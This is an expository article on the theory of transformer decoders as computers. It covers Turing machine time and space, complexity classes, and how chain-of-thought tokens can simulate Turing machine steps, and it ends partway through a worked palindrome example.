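# Comparing transformers with Turing machines: how time and space are defined and what the comparison shows

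## What are running time and space, and what does a transformer decoder compute?

A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time. Computer scientists use it as the standard for measuring how much time and memory a problem requires. A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all of today's large language models. It reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and outputs the next one. Adding each new token to the input and running the network again lets the model write out intermediate results before it answers, so it behaves more like a program running step by step.

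A series of theorems makes this resemblance precise by relating the number of tokens a transformer writes to the number of steps a Turing machine takes, and the length of text the transformer can look back on to the length of tape the machine uses. Almost all of them concern what the network could compute with some choice of weights, which training may or may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove several of the central results in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and caution that proving suitable weights exist does not show that a model can learn to use its intermediate steps well.

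### Turing machines and their two costs

The version that matters here has several tapes. In the textbook definition that Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give, each tape is a line of cells that runs on forever in one direction, and each cell holds one symbol from a finite alphabet Γ. Every tape has its own head, which stands over one cell. The first tape holds the input, and its head can only read. The heads on the other tapes, called work tapes, can read and write. Besides its tapes the machine has a state, which is one item from a finite list Q. The next move depends only on the current state and on the k symbols under the k heads, and a fixed table called the transition function lists the response to every combination:

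δ: Q × Γᵏ → Q × Γᵏ⁻¹ × {left, stay, right}ᵏ

The table takes a state and k symbols and gives a new state, k − 1 symbols to write (none for the read-only tape) and a move for each of the k heads. Each use of the table is one step. A head moves at most one cell per step, so it must pass through every cell in between to get from one end of the input to the other. The table stays the same size however long the input is, so the tapes are the only memory that can grow.

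Theorists mostly study decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about strings. For a machine that decides such a problem, the worst-case time t(n) is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length n, and the worst-case space s(n) is the largest number of tape cells it visits. TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that some multi-tape machine decides within a constant multiple of t(n) steps, and SPACE(s(n)) is defined the same way for cells. The definitions allow a constant multiple because details of the machine, such as the size of its alphabet, are arbitrary. Arora and Barak show, for instance, that reducing a large alphabet Γ to 0, 1 and two special symbols slows a machine by a factor of at most 4 log |Γ|, which doesn't depend on the input.

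Definitions of space differ on whether the input tape counts. *Complexity classes* (Hajnal, 2023) counts only the work tape, which is the sensible choice for studying machines that use far less memory than the input takes up. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) counts the distinct cells visited on all tapes and considers only machines with s(n) ≥ n. For these machines, the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

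Time and space constrain each other. A head reaches at most one new cell per step, so a machine needs time at least proportional to the space it uses. Space also limits time, as Hajnal shows by counting configurations. A configuration of a machine with one work tape consists of the position of the input head (n + 2 possibilities), the position of the work head (s(n) + 1), the contents of the work tape (about |Γ|^s(n)) and the state (|Q|). If a configuration repeated, the machine would loop forever. A machine that halts therefore takes at most c^(s(n) + log(n+1)) steps for some constant c. This bound is exponential in the space, but for s(n) = log n it is polynomial in n.

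### One problem on three machines

A palindrome reads the same in both directions, as 0110 does. Testing for palindromes is one of the easiest problems, but machines that differ only in their tapes or their memory perform differently on it.

With one work tape, the machine works in three phases. It copies the input onto the work tape. It brings the input head back to the start, leaving the work head at the end of the copy. Then it moves the input head right and the work head left, comparing symbols, and rejects at the first mismatch. The transition table for the last phase has entries like "in state *test*, reading 1 and 1: stay in *test*, move the input head right and the work head left". Each phase takes about n steps. Hajnal puts the total at no more than 3n + 3 steps, with about n cells of work tape.

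Without a work tape, the machine has to write on its input instead. It marks the first unmarked symbol, stores its value in its state, moves to the last unmarked symbol, compares the two, marks that symbol, and goes back for the next one. Each trip is shorter than the one before, and the trips total about n²/2 steps for a string of n symbols. For 1,000 symbols, that is about 500,000 steps, compared with 3,003 for the machine with a work tape.

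A cleverer single-tape program can reduce the running time only by a constant factor. Lyuu (2021) credits Hennie with proving this in 1965. York University's *Time lower bound for palindromes* (2008) explains intuitively that the head has to make many trips because the symbols to compare are far apart and it can carry only a little information per trip.

Katz (2007) turns this into a proof in *Notes on Complexity Theory*. Consider inputs made of a string x of n/4 bits, then n/2 filler symbols, then x reversed. The crossing sequence at a boundary between two filler cells is the list of the machine's states each time the head crosses that boundary. It contains all the information that passes between the two sides of the tape. Suppose two different strings x and y produced the same crossing sequence somewhere in the filler. Then the machine would also accept the left part of x's input joined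 to the right part of y's, since neither side would behave any differently. But the joined string is not a palindrome, so no two of the 2^(n/4) choices of x can share a crossing sequence. If the machine has |Q| states, there are only about |Q|^t sequences of length up to t, so for some x even the shortest crossing sequence has a length proportional to n. The filler has about n/2 boundaries and every crossing takes a step, so the running time on that input is at least proportional to n².

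The third machine keeps its read-only input and its work tape but may use only about log n work cells, which is enough for a few counters that can each hold a position in the input, but not for a copy of the input. The machine uses a counter to move to symbol i, stores that symbol in its state, moves to the mirror position n + 1 − i, compares the two symbols, and repeats the process for i + 1. This takes about n trips of up to n steps each, so the running time is again roughly n². Slides from Northeastern University's *Lower bounds* give n² as a lower bound for this case too, as long as the machine has no random access to its input. That bound is too high by a logarithmic factor, because the machine can carry a block of log n bits on each trip instead of a single bit, which reduces the time to about n²/log n.

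The block trick works for any amount of memory s between log n and n. The machine carries s bits per trip, makes n/s trips, and finishes in about n²/s steps. With √n cells, for example, the test takes about n^1.5 steps. Katz's gluing argument also still applies. Each crossing of a boundary in the input now carries the state and the contents of the work tape, which together are a constant multiple of s bits, so the machine must cross each boundary at least about n/s times. For this problem, time multiplied by space is therefore at least proportional to n², and a machine with twice the memory needs about half the time.

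### Inside a decoder

A decoder is a transformer that predicts the next token from the tokens before it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) describes a decoder's parts in the order that data passes through them.

The decoder first embeds the input. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector of d numbers, and so does each position. The decoder adds each input token's vector to the vector for its position, so a sequence of n tokens becomes a sequence of n vectors, each of which encodes a token and its position.

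The next step, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. The network multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it scores the relevance of each position j by taking the dot product of i's query with j's key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A decoder sets the scores of all positions after i to minus infinity so that they get no weight. A weighting function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A layer usually contains several of these units in parallel, called attention heads, and adds their outputs to the existing vector at position i. Attention heads are unrelated to the heads of a Turing machine, although the theorems discussed later pair them.

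After that, a feed-forward network works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries with zero, multiplies by a second matrix, adds another constant vector, and again adds the result to the vector it started with. Attention and the feed-forward network together form one layer, and the data passes through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Real transformers also rescale their vectors between these operations (layer normalisation). Kolaitis and Sengupta leave this out of their definitions but warn that it can drastically change what the network can express, depending on how one models it.

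At the end, the decoder maps the vector at the last position to a token. In practice a chatbot often draws that token at random from a probability distribution. The theory generally takes the deterministic version, in which the same sequence always produces the same next token. Call this function f. Merrill and Sabharwal then define a longer run by repetition, where the dot stands for appending:

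f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

The weights never change during this process. One run can affect later runs only through the token it writes and through intermediate vectors that the decoder could recompute from the tokens. The growing text serves the same purpose as a Turing machine's tape, except that the decoder can only append to it, not overwrite earlier tokens.

Theory and practice often use different weighting functions. Practical models use softmax, which gives position j the weight exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every position gets some weight, however small. Hard attention is an idealisation that puts all the weight on the highest score, so the same three positions get 1, 0 and 0. If two positions tie for the highest score, unique hard attention picks one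 of them, for example the leftmost. Averaging hard attention, which Merrill and Sabharwal call saturated attention, splits the weight evenly between them. With averaging hard attention, scores of 2, 2 and 0 give weights of ½, ½ and 0, while softmax gives about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

The tie rule matters because averaging makes it possible to count. If all n positions tie and each one's value is its own bit, the average is the fraction of ones in the input. Unique hard attention can't take such an average in a single step. Both forms of hard attention are convenient for proofs because they let a head look up one earlier position without interference from the rest.

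A decoder with suitable weights can use such lookups to recognize palindromes in about n/2 tokens. When it writes its j-th new token, one attention head fetches input symbol j and a second fetches its mirror image at n + 1 − j. The feed-forward network compares the two, and the new token records whether any pair so far has differed. This kind of lookup, attention to one computed position, is the central device in Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions. Because no tape head has to move across the input, the decoder needs neither a copy of the input nor n² steps. However, each token takes a full run of the network, and whether one token can fairly be compared with one Turing machine step is a separate question.

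### The complexity classes

Theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. Seven classes come up in the results on transformers, and the smallest three are defined by circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates, and each input length has its own circuit. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, so depth measures time when all gates at one level work in parallel. The circuits here are uniform, meaning that a simple procedure can generate the circuit for any input length n.

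| Class | Permitted resources | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Polynomial size, constant depth; NOT, AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Is the string a palindrome? |
| TC0 | As AC0, plus majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC1 | Polynomial size, depth proportional to log n; gates with at most two inputs | Does a fixed finite automaton accept the string? |
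| L | A Turing machine with space proportional to log n | Does a path join two points of an undirected graph? |
| NL | As L, but the machine may guess, and accepts if some series of guesses leads to "yes" | Does a path lead from one point to another along one-way edges? |
| P | A Turing machine with polynomial time | Can a set of Horn clauses (rules such as "if a and b, then c") all hold at once? |
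| PSPACE | A Turing machine with polynomial space | Is a logical formula true if its variables are bound by "for all" and "there exists"? |

A finite automaton, in the NC1 row, is a machine with states but no tape to write on, and it reads its input once from left to right. The palindrome test is in the lowest class because a circuit can compare all n/2 pairs at once and feed the results into one AND gate. The other examples are complete for their classes (for NC1, this holds for certain automata), so they are among the hardest problems there. If one of them belonged to a smaller class, higher up in the table, every other problem in its class would too.

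Each class in the table contains the ones above it. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, since no AC0 circuit family computes majority. NL is strictly smaller than PSPACE, since Savitch's theorem places NL within space (log n)² and the space hierarchy theorem shows that polynomial space decides more than that. So at least one of the steps from NL to P and from P to PSPACE is strict, though these theorems don't determine which.

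As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether TC0 equals P as an open question. If it does, TC0, NC1, L, NL and P are all the same class. This matters for transformers because TC0 is the upper limit for decoders that answer at once, at least when their numbers have about log n bits of precision. A constant number of layers translates into a circuit of constant depth, and computing attention's averages requires majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal's result that such decoders cannot decide directed graph connectivity therefore assumes that NL does not collapse to TC0. Most theorists believe this assumption, but it is unproven.

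### Simulation

To compare two kinds of machine, theorists show how one can simulate the other by reproducing its run step by step. The extra work per simulated step is called the overhead. Arora and Barak give a simple example in which a machine with one work tape simulates a machine with k work tapes. It interleaves the k tapes on its single tape, storing the first in cells 1, k + 1, 2k + 1 and so on, and marks the k cells where the simulated heads are. For each simulated step, it sweeps across the tape to read the marked symbols, checks the transition table, and sweeps back to make the changes. A run of T steps never reaches beyond the first kT cells, so each simulated step takes at most about 5kT real steps, and the whole run takes at most 5kT².

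The same method works when the input shares the one tape. In that case, the palindrome bound shows that no method can do better in general, because recognizing palindromes takes linear time on two tapes but quadratic time on one. What we can conclude from a simulation depends on its overhead. Quadratic overhead removes the difference between an algorithm that takes n steps and one that takes n², but it doesn't change P, since the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

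A single Turing machine can also simulate all others. Arora and Barak describe such a universal Turing machine, which reads the transition table of any machine M as part of its input and then imitates M. If M runs for T steps, the simulation takes at most a constant times T log T steps, where the constant depends on M but not on the length of M's input.

A simulation in one direction shows that one model is at least as powerful as another, but not whether the two are equally powerful. Suppose machines of type A can reproduce any t-step run of type B in f(t) steps. Then A can decide in time f(t(n)) whatever B decides in time t(n), but A may be far more powerful than B. For example, a Turing machine can simulate any finite automaton step by step with no overhead. It can also recognise palindromes, which no finite automaton can do because a fixed number of states cannot store the first half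 of an arbitrarily long string (UMass lecture notes).

A construction that makes a decoder simulate a Turing machine gives a lower bound on what decoders can do, and a Turing machine program that simulates the decoder gives an upper bound. Merrill and Sabharwal prove one of each. The gap between the two simulations' overheads determines how closely the number of tokens corresponds to the number of steps. Both simulations must also account for every resource used. For example, a decoder that can store numbers with unlimited digits could keep an entire tape in one number, and its token count would then be a poor measure of the work it does.

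## What counts as one step of a transformer?

Merrill and Sabharwal measure a decoder's running time in decoding steps. In each step, the decoder runs once on the text so far and appends one token. These steps are easy to count, but unlike a Turing machine's steps, they can differ in how much computation they take, which the count does not reflect.

### Defining CoT(t(n))

As defined earlier, fᵏ(x) is the input x followed by the k tokens that a decoder f generates. Deciding a yes-or-no problem also requires a number of steps t(n), which depends only on the input length n, and a rule for reading the answer. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026), the decoder accepts x if the last token after t(n) steps is 1, and rejects it otherwise. CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that some decoder decides correctly on every input within a constant multiple of t(n)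 steps.

For example, the palindrome decoder described earlier writes about n/2 tokens, so the palindrome problem is in CoT(n). CoT(t(n)) ignores constant factors, as TIME(t(n)) does, so the class is the same whether a construction writes one token or five for each step it simulates.

A single decoder has to handle inputs of every length, just as a single Turing machine does. Merrill and Sabharwal relax this in one respect by letting the precision grow to a constant multiple of log(n + t(n)) bits, which is enough to store a position in the text. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, go further and define a class with the same name that allows a different transformer for each input length. Their class includes some problems that no Turing machine can solve, because if the right answer depends only on the input's length, then for each length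 some transformer always writes that answer. Theorems about one version of the class therefore may not hold for the other.

### What the token count leaves out

In Merrill and Sabharwal's definition, the budget t(n) counts only the steps after the decoder has taken in the n input tokens. A class like CoT(log n) therefore makes sense, because the decoder can use the whole input even though it writes only on the order of log n tokens. By contrast, a Turing machine that stops after log n steps can have read only the first log n symbols, because its head moves one cell at a time.

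The budget also doesn't account for the growing amount of computation in each decoding step, which attends to all the tokens before it. A Turing machine's millionth step takes no more computation than its first, because every step reads k cells and uses a table of fixed size.

Suppose a decoder reads 1,000 tokens and then generates 10,000. An attention head compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The first generated token has 1,000 tokens before it and the last has 10,999, so the total for one head in one layer is

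10,000 × 1,000 + (10,000 × 9,999)/2 = 59,995,000

or about 60 million comparisons. Reading the input takes only about half a million, one for each pair of input tokens.

This calculation assumes that the decoder keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in a KV cache. Taken literally, the definition of fᵏ reruns the decoder on the whole text at every step, which would bring the total to about 222 billion comparisons. The cache reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of more than 3,000 without changing the output or the number of decoding steps.

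### Tokens, layers and arithmetic

Each step of a Turing machine does a bounded amount of work, so the number of steps measures both how many operations must run in sequence and how much work the machine does in total. A decoder does many operations in parallel within each step, so its total work can be much larger than the number of operations that must run in sequence. One can measure its time by counting tokens, the layers that data must pass through in sequence, or the total arithmetic operations. The table compares three runs of a decoder with 32 layers.

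| | 1,000 tokens in, 10,000 out | 1,000 in, 20,000 out | 10,000 in, 1,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Layers in sequence, after reading | 320,000 | 640,000 | 32,000 |
| Comparisons per head per layer, after reading | 59,995,000 | 219,990,000 | 10,499,500 |
| Comparisons per head per layer, while reading | 499,500 | 499,500 | 49,995,000 |

The first and last runs both end with 11,000 tokens of text and make the same number of comparisons overall, but counting written tokens makes one ten times longer than the other. This count is closer to the number of layers run in sequence than to the total number of comparisons. A decoder can process all the input positions in parallel, so it reads 10,000 tokens in 32 sequential layers but needs 320,000 to write 10,000 tokens.

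In a decoder of fixed depth, the number of layers computed in sequence is proportional to the number of tokens. This no longer holds if the depth grows with the length of the computation, as in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), where the network's depth is proportional to the logarithm of the longest run it must handle. A layer is also a rather vague unit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask, for instance, whether a normalisation operation should count as a separate layer, and they measure the depth of an equivalent circuit instead.

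Total arithmetic, however, grows faster than the output length. Doubling the output from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens multiplies the number of comparisons by about 3.7, and the factor approaches 4 for very long outputs. This quadratic growth appears again when a Turing machine simulates a decoder.

In practice the growth is slower, because much of the work for each token, such as that of the feed-forward networks, does not depend on the length of the text. *InftyThink* (2025) splits the arithmetic into a fixed amount per token and an attention part that grows quadratically. The quadratic part dominates in small models, but in larger ones it overtakes the feed-forward networks only when the output is extremely long.

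*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect on rented graphics processors by comparing the cost of generating a token with context windows of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens. The longer window made each token 3.6 times as expensive for the model GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. These increases are well below the sixteenfold increase in window length. Users rarely notice the difference, because providers usually charge a fixed price per million tokens.

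Xu and Sato concede that counting steps may seem unfair as a measure of raw computation, but defend it as a measure of delay. With a cache, a decoding step needs little arithmetic and spends most of its time fetching stored data from memory. But the stored data grows with every token. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the 123-billion-parameter model Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes for each token. At the end of the 11,000-token run, it would have to fetch nearly 4 gigabytes of cached data for every new token, compared with 0.36 gigabytes at the start. Belcak and colleagues found that, on a desktop machine, the delay per token roughly doubled for several models over the range of lengths they tested. The token count is therefore a fair but imperfect measure of delay, and a less accurate measure of total work.

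### When does a run end?

With a fixed budget, a run always lasts t(n) steps, so a decoder that reaches the answer early has to keep repeating it until the budget runs out. Alternatively, a halting token can end the run. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines a run this way, with the transformer generating tokens until it produces one from a designated set of terminal tokens.

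With a halting token, the number of steps can differ between inputs of the same length. The palindrome decoder could stop after one comparison if the string begins with 0 and ends with 1. In *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), a transformer records the steps of a simulated machine until the machine reaches a halting instruction, then writes the output and an end marker. The number of tokens is proportional to the number of steps the machine actually takes plus the length of the output.

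The two conventions also differ in which problems they can cover. For any computable budget t(n), a Turing machine can simulate every decoder with that budget within some computable time limit. By the time hierarchy theorem, some decidable problems take longer than that limit, so no decoder with that budget can solve them. A larger computable budget may allow decoders to solve more problems, but some decidable problems will still be out of reach.

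Choosing a separate budget for each problem would help, since every machine that always halts has some worst-case running time. But the budget must then be worked out before the run starts, which is hard for a program that searches until it finds something. The budget could also give the decoder information that no Turing machine can compute. Suppose t(n) were the length of the longest halting run of a universal Turing machine on inputs of length n. A decoder could imitate the machine for t(n) steps and write 1 if the machine had halted by then. It would solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. Le and colleagues rule out such budgets in their theorem by requiring a time-constructible function, which means roughly that a Turing machine can compute the budget within the time the budget allows.

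A decoder with a halting token can simulate a Turing machine until the machine halts, so nobody needs to know the running time in advance. Le and colleagues credit Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) with proving that transformers with enough steps can compute anything a Turing machine can. However, some runs never end, and no general procedure can identify all of them beforehand.

A halting token is not enough, because the network must also be able to keep track of an ever longer text. The construction in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* stops when the simulated machine does, but it is guaranteed to work only for runs up to a length chosen when the network is built.

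### Decisions and probability distributions

Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, object to the whole comparison. They call it a "category error", because Turing machines decide whether a string belongs to a language, whereas language models define probability distributions over strings. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including an end-of-string token, EOS. The probability of a complete string y = y₁…y_m is the product

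p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_m | y₁…y_{m−1}) · p(EOS | y)

EOS is the probabilistic counterpart of a halting token, and a model may likewise never generate it. If a model stops with probability 1/4 after the first token, 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third and so on, half of its runs never end, so the probabilities of all finite strings add up to only 1/2. Nowak and colleagues' definition of a language model allows for this.

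Another objection concerns the alphabet. A transformer that simulates a Turing machine usually writes extra symbols to record the machine's states and head movements. It therefore produces a different set of strings from the machine, so the two can't define the same distribution.

One remedy changes both sides of the comparison. It uses a probabilistic Turing machine, which picks each move at random according to fixed weights and writes its result on an output tape. Like a language model, this machine defines a distribution over strings. The remedy also lets the transformer write its chain of thought, then deletes the intermediate symbols. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that leave that answer after the deletion.

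Suppose a model starts with one of three chains of thought. Chains A and B have probabilities 0.30 and 0.25 and lead to "yes", while chain C has probability 0.45 and leads to "no". After the chain is deleted, "yes" has probability 0.55, although the most likely chain leads to "no".

With these definitions, Nowak and colleagues prove that for every probabilistic Turing machine, some transformer with a chain of thought gives each output string the same probability, and that the converse also holds. The transformer writes down enough about each random move to reconstruct the machine's configuration and the probabilities of its next moves. The proof uses hard attention and precision that grows without limit, and leaves out layer normalisation. The result answers the objection by showing which distributions are possible, but it sets no limit on the number of tokens and so does not provide a measure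 of time.

Most theorems handle the mismatch more simply by assuming greedy decoding, in which the decoder always writes the most probable next token. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that sampling is the only source of randomness in a decoder, so removing it leaves the deterministic function f. TIME, SPACE and P also describe deterministic machines, so a proof has to follow only one run, which can be checked step by step.

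Sampling would make exact simulation harder because softmax gives every token some probability, including the wrong ones. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, a run of 10,000 tokens would be free of errors only about 37% of the time. A proof would need an error rate per token well below 1/t(n) or a way to correct mistakes.

Greedy decoding also has a drawback. In the three-chain example, it follows chain C and always answers "no", while sampling usually answers "yes". Xu and Sato identify a more general loss in approximate counting, such as estimating how many assignments of true and false satisfy a formula made of ANDs joined by ORs. Random sampling solves this problem efficiently, but computer scientists know of no deterministic method with the same guarantee. Xu and Sato prove that sampling decoders can make such estimates in polynomially many steps. For some counting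 problems, deterministic computation of polynomial length cannot match them, assuming that randomised approximation is strictly more powerful than deterministic approximation for this type of problem.

Results about decisions often carry over to probabilities. Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, checked several of them and found that most do. One exception concerns counter-free automata, a restricted kind of finite automaton. Deterministic and nondeterministic versions accept the same languages, but when they assign probabilities, the nondeterministic ones can produce more distributions. Transformers that use a certain form of unique hard attention and write no intermediate tokens match only the deterministic ones. Nowak and colleagues show that a chain of thought closes this gap even at constant precision, because the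 transformer can write down the automaton's randomly chosen state and read it at the next step.

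## How does a transformer carry out a Turing machine's run, one token per step?

With greedy decoding, a decoder is a fixed function from a text to the next token. Merrill and Sabharwal show how to choose its weights so that each new token reproduces one step of a given Turing machine. If a multi-tape machine decides a problem in t(n) steps, some decoder can therefore decide it with about t(n) tokens:

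TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

The main difficulty is that a Turing machine changes its tape in place, while a decoder can only add to its text. In the proof, the decoder writes down only what changed at each step, because copying out the whole tape would take about s(n) tokens per step for a machine that uses s(n) cells. To read a cell, the decoder finds the last token that changed it.

### Finite automata

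A finite automaton has no tape, so it is easier to simulate. The decoder writes the automaton's states one after another. At each step, the token it has just written gives the current state, and an attention head fetches the next input symbol. The feed-forward network then applies the automaton's transition table to compute the next state.

For example, one automaton checks whether a string contains an even number of ones. On the input 0110, the decoder writes *even* for the starting state, then *even*, *odd*, *even*, *even* for the four symbols, and finally 1 for "accept". An input of n symbols takes about n decoding steps.

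Decoders with logarithmic precision can simulate every finite automaton if they write a chain of thought whose length is linear in the input. They probably cannot do so without a chain of thought, because that would imply that TC0 equals NC1.

### Tokens that record changes

To simulate a Turing machine, the decoder writes one token per step, which records the machine's new state, the symbols it writes and the direction each head moves. There are finitely many combinations, so the same set of tokens works for inputs of any length. For example, a machine with one tape, eight states, four symbols and two possible moves needs at most 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 different tokens. This way of recording a run has become common. *PENCIL* (2025), for instance, uses it as a standard construction.

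The weights of the feed-forward network encode the Turing machine's transition table, so each machine has its own decoder. The number of layers and the size of the vectors may depend on the machine but not on the input.

To choose the next token, the decoder needs the current state and the symbol under each head. The latest token contains the state, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the symbols are harder to find because no token lists the tape's contents. The decoder first computes each head's position, then finds the symbol the machine last wrote there.

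The tape head's position is the sum of its moves so far, but attention computes averages. Let i be the position of the latest token in the text, counting from a start marker at position 0. One attention head weights the i earlier positions equally and averages the moves recorded there, counting input symbols as 0, which gives the sum of those moves divided by i. The network then adds the latest token's move, also divided by i, to get h/i, where h is the tape head's current cell. A second attention head computes 1/i by averaging a value that is 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else.

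The decoder now has h/i and 1/i, but not h. Because i changes from token to token, cell 4 appears as 4/9 at position 9 and as 4/16 at position 16, and the decoder has to match both values to the same cell.

### The layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which transformers already contain. In its simplest form, it subtracts the mean from every entry of a vector and divides the result by its length. They apply it to four numbers and call the result the layer-norm hash:

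φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y)

The four entries add up to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. The length of the vector is √(2x² + 2y²), which gives

φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²)

Now insert x = h/i and y = 1/i. The length becomes √(2h² + 2)/i, and the factor i cancels:

φ(h/i, 1/i) = (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) · i/√(2h² + 2) = (h, 1, −h, −1) / √(2h² + 2) = φ(h, 1)

The hash therefore depends only on the cell h, not on where in the text the decoder computes it. The points (4/9, 1/9) and (4/16, 1/16) lie on the same line through the origin, and normalisation keeps a point's direction but discards its distance.

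The hash must also tell different cells apart. For two numbers q and k, the inner product of their hashes is

φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (2qk + 2) / √((2q² + 2)(2k² + 2)) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

Two vectors of length 1 can't have an inner product above 1. If this one equals 1, then (qk + 1)² = (q² + 1)(k² + 1). Multiplying out both sides gives

q²k² + 2qk + 1 = q²k² + q² + k² + 1

and so (q − k)² = 0. The inner product is 1 only when q = k. An attention head that uses the hash of the wanted cell as its query, and the hashes of earlier cells as keys, therefore gives its highest score to exactly the tokens that concern the wanted cell.

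However, cells far from the start are hard to tell apart. The hashes of cells 3 and 4 have an inner product of 0.997, but for cells 99 and 100 it is only about 5 × 10⁻⁹ below 1. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for cells i − 1 and i the gap from 1 is at least 1/(2i⁴). Writing down a number that small takes about 4 log₂ i bits, so logarithmic precision is enough in theory. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which is too coarse to separate cells 99 and 100. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* also warns that rounding to 32 bits can break such constructions even on short texts.

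### Finding the latest write

A machine may visit the same cell many times. It writes a symbol at every visit, even if it only rewrites the one already there, so the cell contains whatever the latest visit wrote. If attention used the hash alone, every visit to the cell would get the same score of 1, and averaging hard attention would blend old and new symbols.

To prevent this, Merrill and Sabharwal subtract a small penalty from each score. The penalty is lower for later tokens, so the latest visit wins. They build it from the reciprocals of positions, which attention can supply, by taking differences:

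1/(i − 1) − 1/i = 1/(i(i − 1))

Taking differences twice more gives 6/(i(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3)), which is then divided by 100. The first four positions use a separate formula because the denominator would be zero or too small there.

The penalty has to break ties between visits to the same cell without ever giving a wrong cell the highest score. This is possible because the tape head needs at least h steps to reach a cell at distance h from its start, so any token that records a write there comes late enough for its penalty to be smaller than the gap between that cell's hash and its neighbours' hashes.

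If the head is on a work-tape cell it has never visited, the lookup returns a token about some other cell. To detect this, the decoder fetches that other cell's hash along with the symbol and compares it with the hash of the current cell. If they differ, the current cell is still blank. The decoder reads the input tape similarly, but the keys are the hashes of input positions 1 to n. If the head has moved beyond the input, no key matches and the decoder again reads a blank.

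In this proof, an attention head attends only to tokens before the current one. Averaging the moves before a token therefore gives the cell where that token's write took place, which the lookup uses as a key. The lookup can also skip the latest token, because Merrill and Sabharwal's machines move every tape head at every step, so the latest write is never on the current cell. If a tape head could stay in place, the symbol under it after such a step would be in the latest token, where the feed-forward network could read it directly.

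Once the decoder has the state and all the symbols, the feed-forward network applies the transition table and the decoder writes the next token. When the machine reaches a halting state, the decoder copies the machine's output, one symbol per token. For a yes-or-no question, the output is a single token.

### A palindrome, token by token

The palindrome machine without a work tape, described earlier, is a good example because it overwrites cells and returns to them later. In state *take*, it marks the first unmarked symbol by writing x. In *carry 0* or *carry 1*, it moves right until it has passed the last unmarked symbol. It then steps back in *check 0* or *check 1* to compare that symbol with the one it marked, and goes left again in *return*.

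The machine's only tape initially contains the input, so the lookup rule is slightly different. The decoder takes the symbol from the head's latest visit to the cell, or from the input if the head has not been there before. The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) use this rule for this kind of simulation.

The table shows the run on 0110. Before the first step, a start token puts the machine in state *take* and its head on cell 1.

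| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Where the decoder finds it | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | input | (carry 0, x, right) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | input | (carry 0, 1, right) |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | input | (carry 0, 1, right) |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | input | (carry 0, 0, right) |
| 5 | 5 | blank | no match | (check 0, blank, left) |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | step 4 | (return, x, left) |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | step 3 | (return, 1, left) |
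| 8 | 2 | 1 | step 2 | (return, 1, left) |
| 9 | 1 | x | step 1 | (take, x, right) |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | step 8 | (carry 1, x, right) |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | step 7 | (carry 1, 1, right) |
| 12 | 4 | x | step 6 | (check 1, x, left) |
| 13 | 3 | 1 | step 11 | (return, x, left) |
| 14 | 2 | x | step 10 | (take, x, right) |
| 15 | 3 | x | step 13 | (accept, x, right) |

The decoder then writes 1, for "accept". Including the start token and the answer, it has written 17 tokens.

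Step 12 shows a complete lookup. The start marker is at position 0, the input at positions 1 to 4, the start token at 5, and the token for step 11 at position 16. The moves recorded before position 16 add up to 3, so the averaging head returns 3/16. The latest token records a move to the right, which adds 1/16, and the decoder has 4/16 for the position of the tape head. Together with 1/16, this gives the hash

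φ(4/16, 1/16) = (4, 1, −4, −1)/√34 ≈ (0.686, 0.171, −0.686, −0.171)

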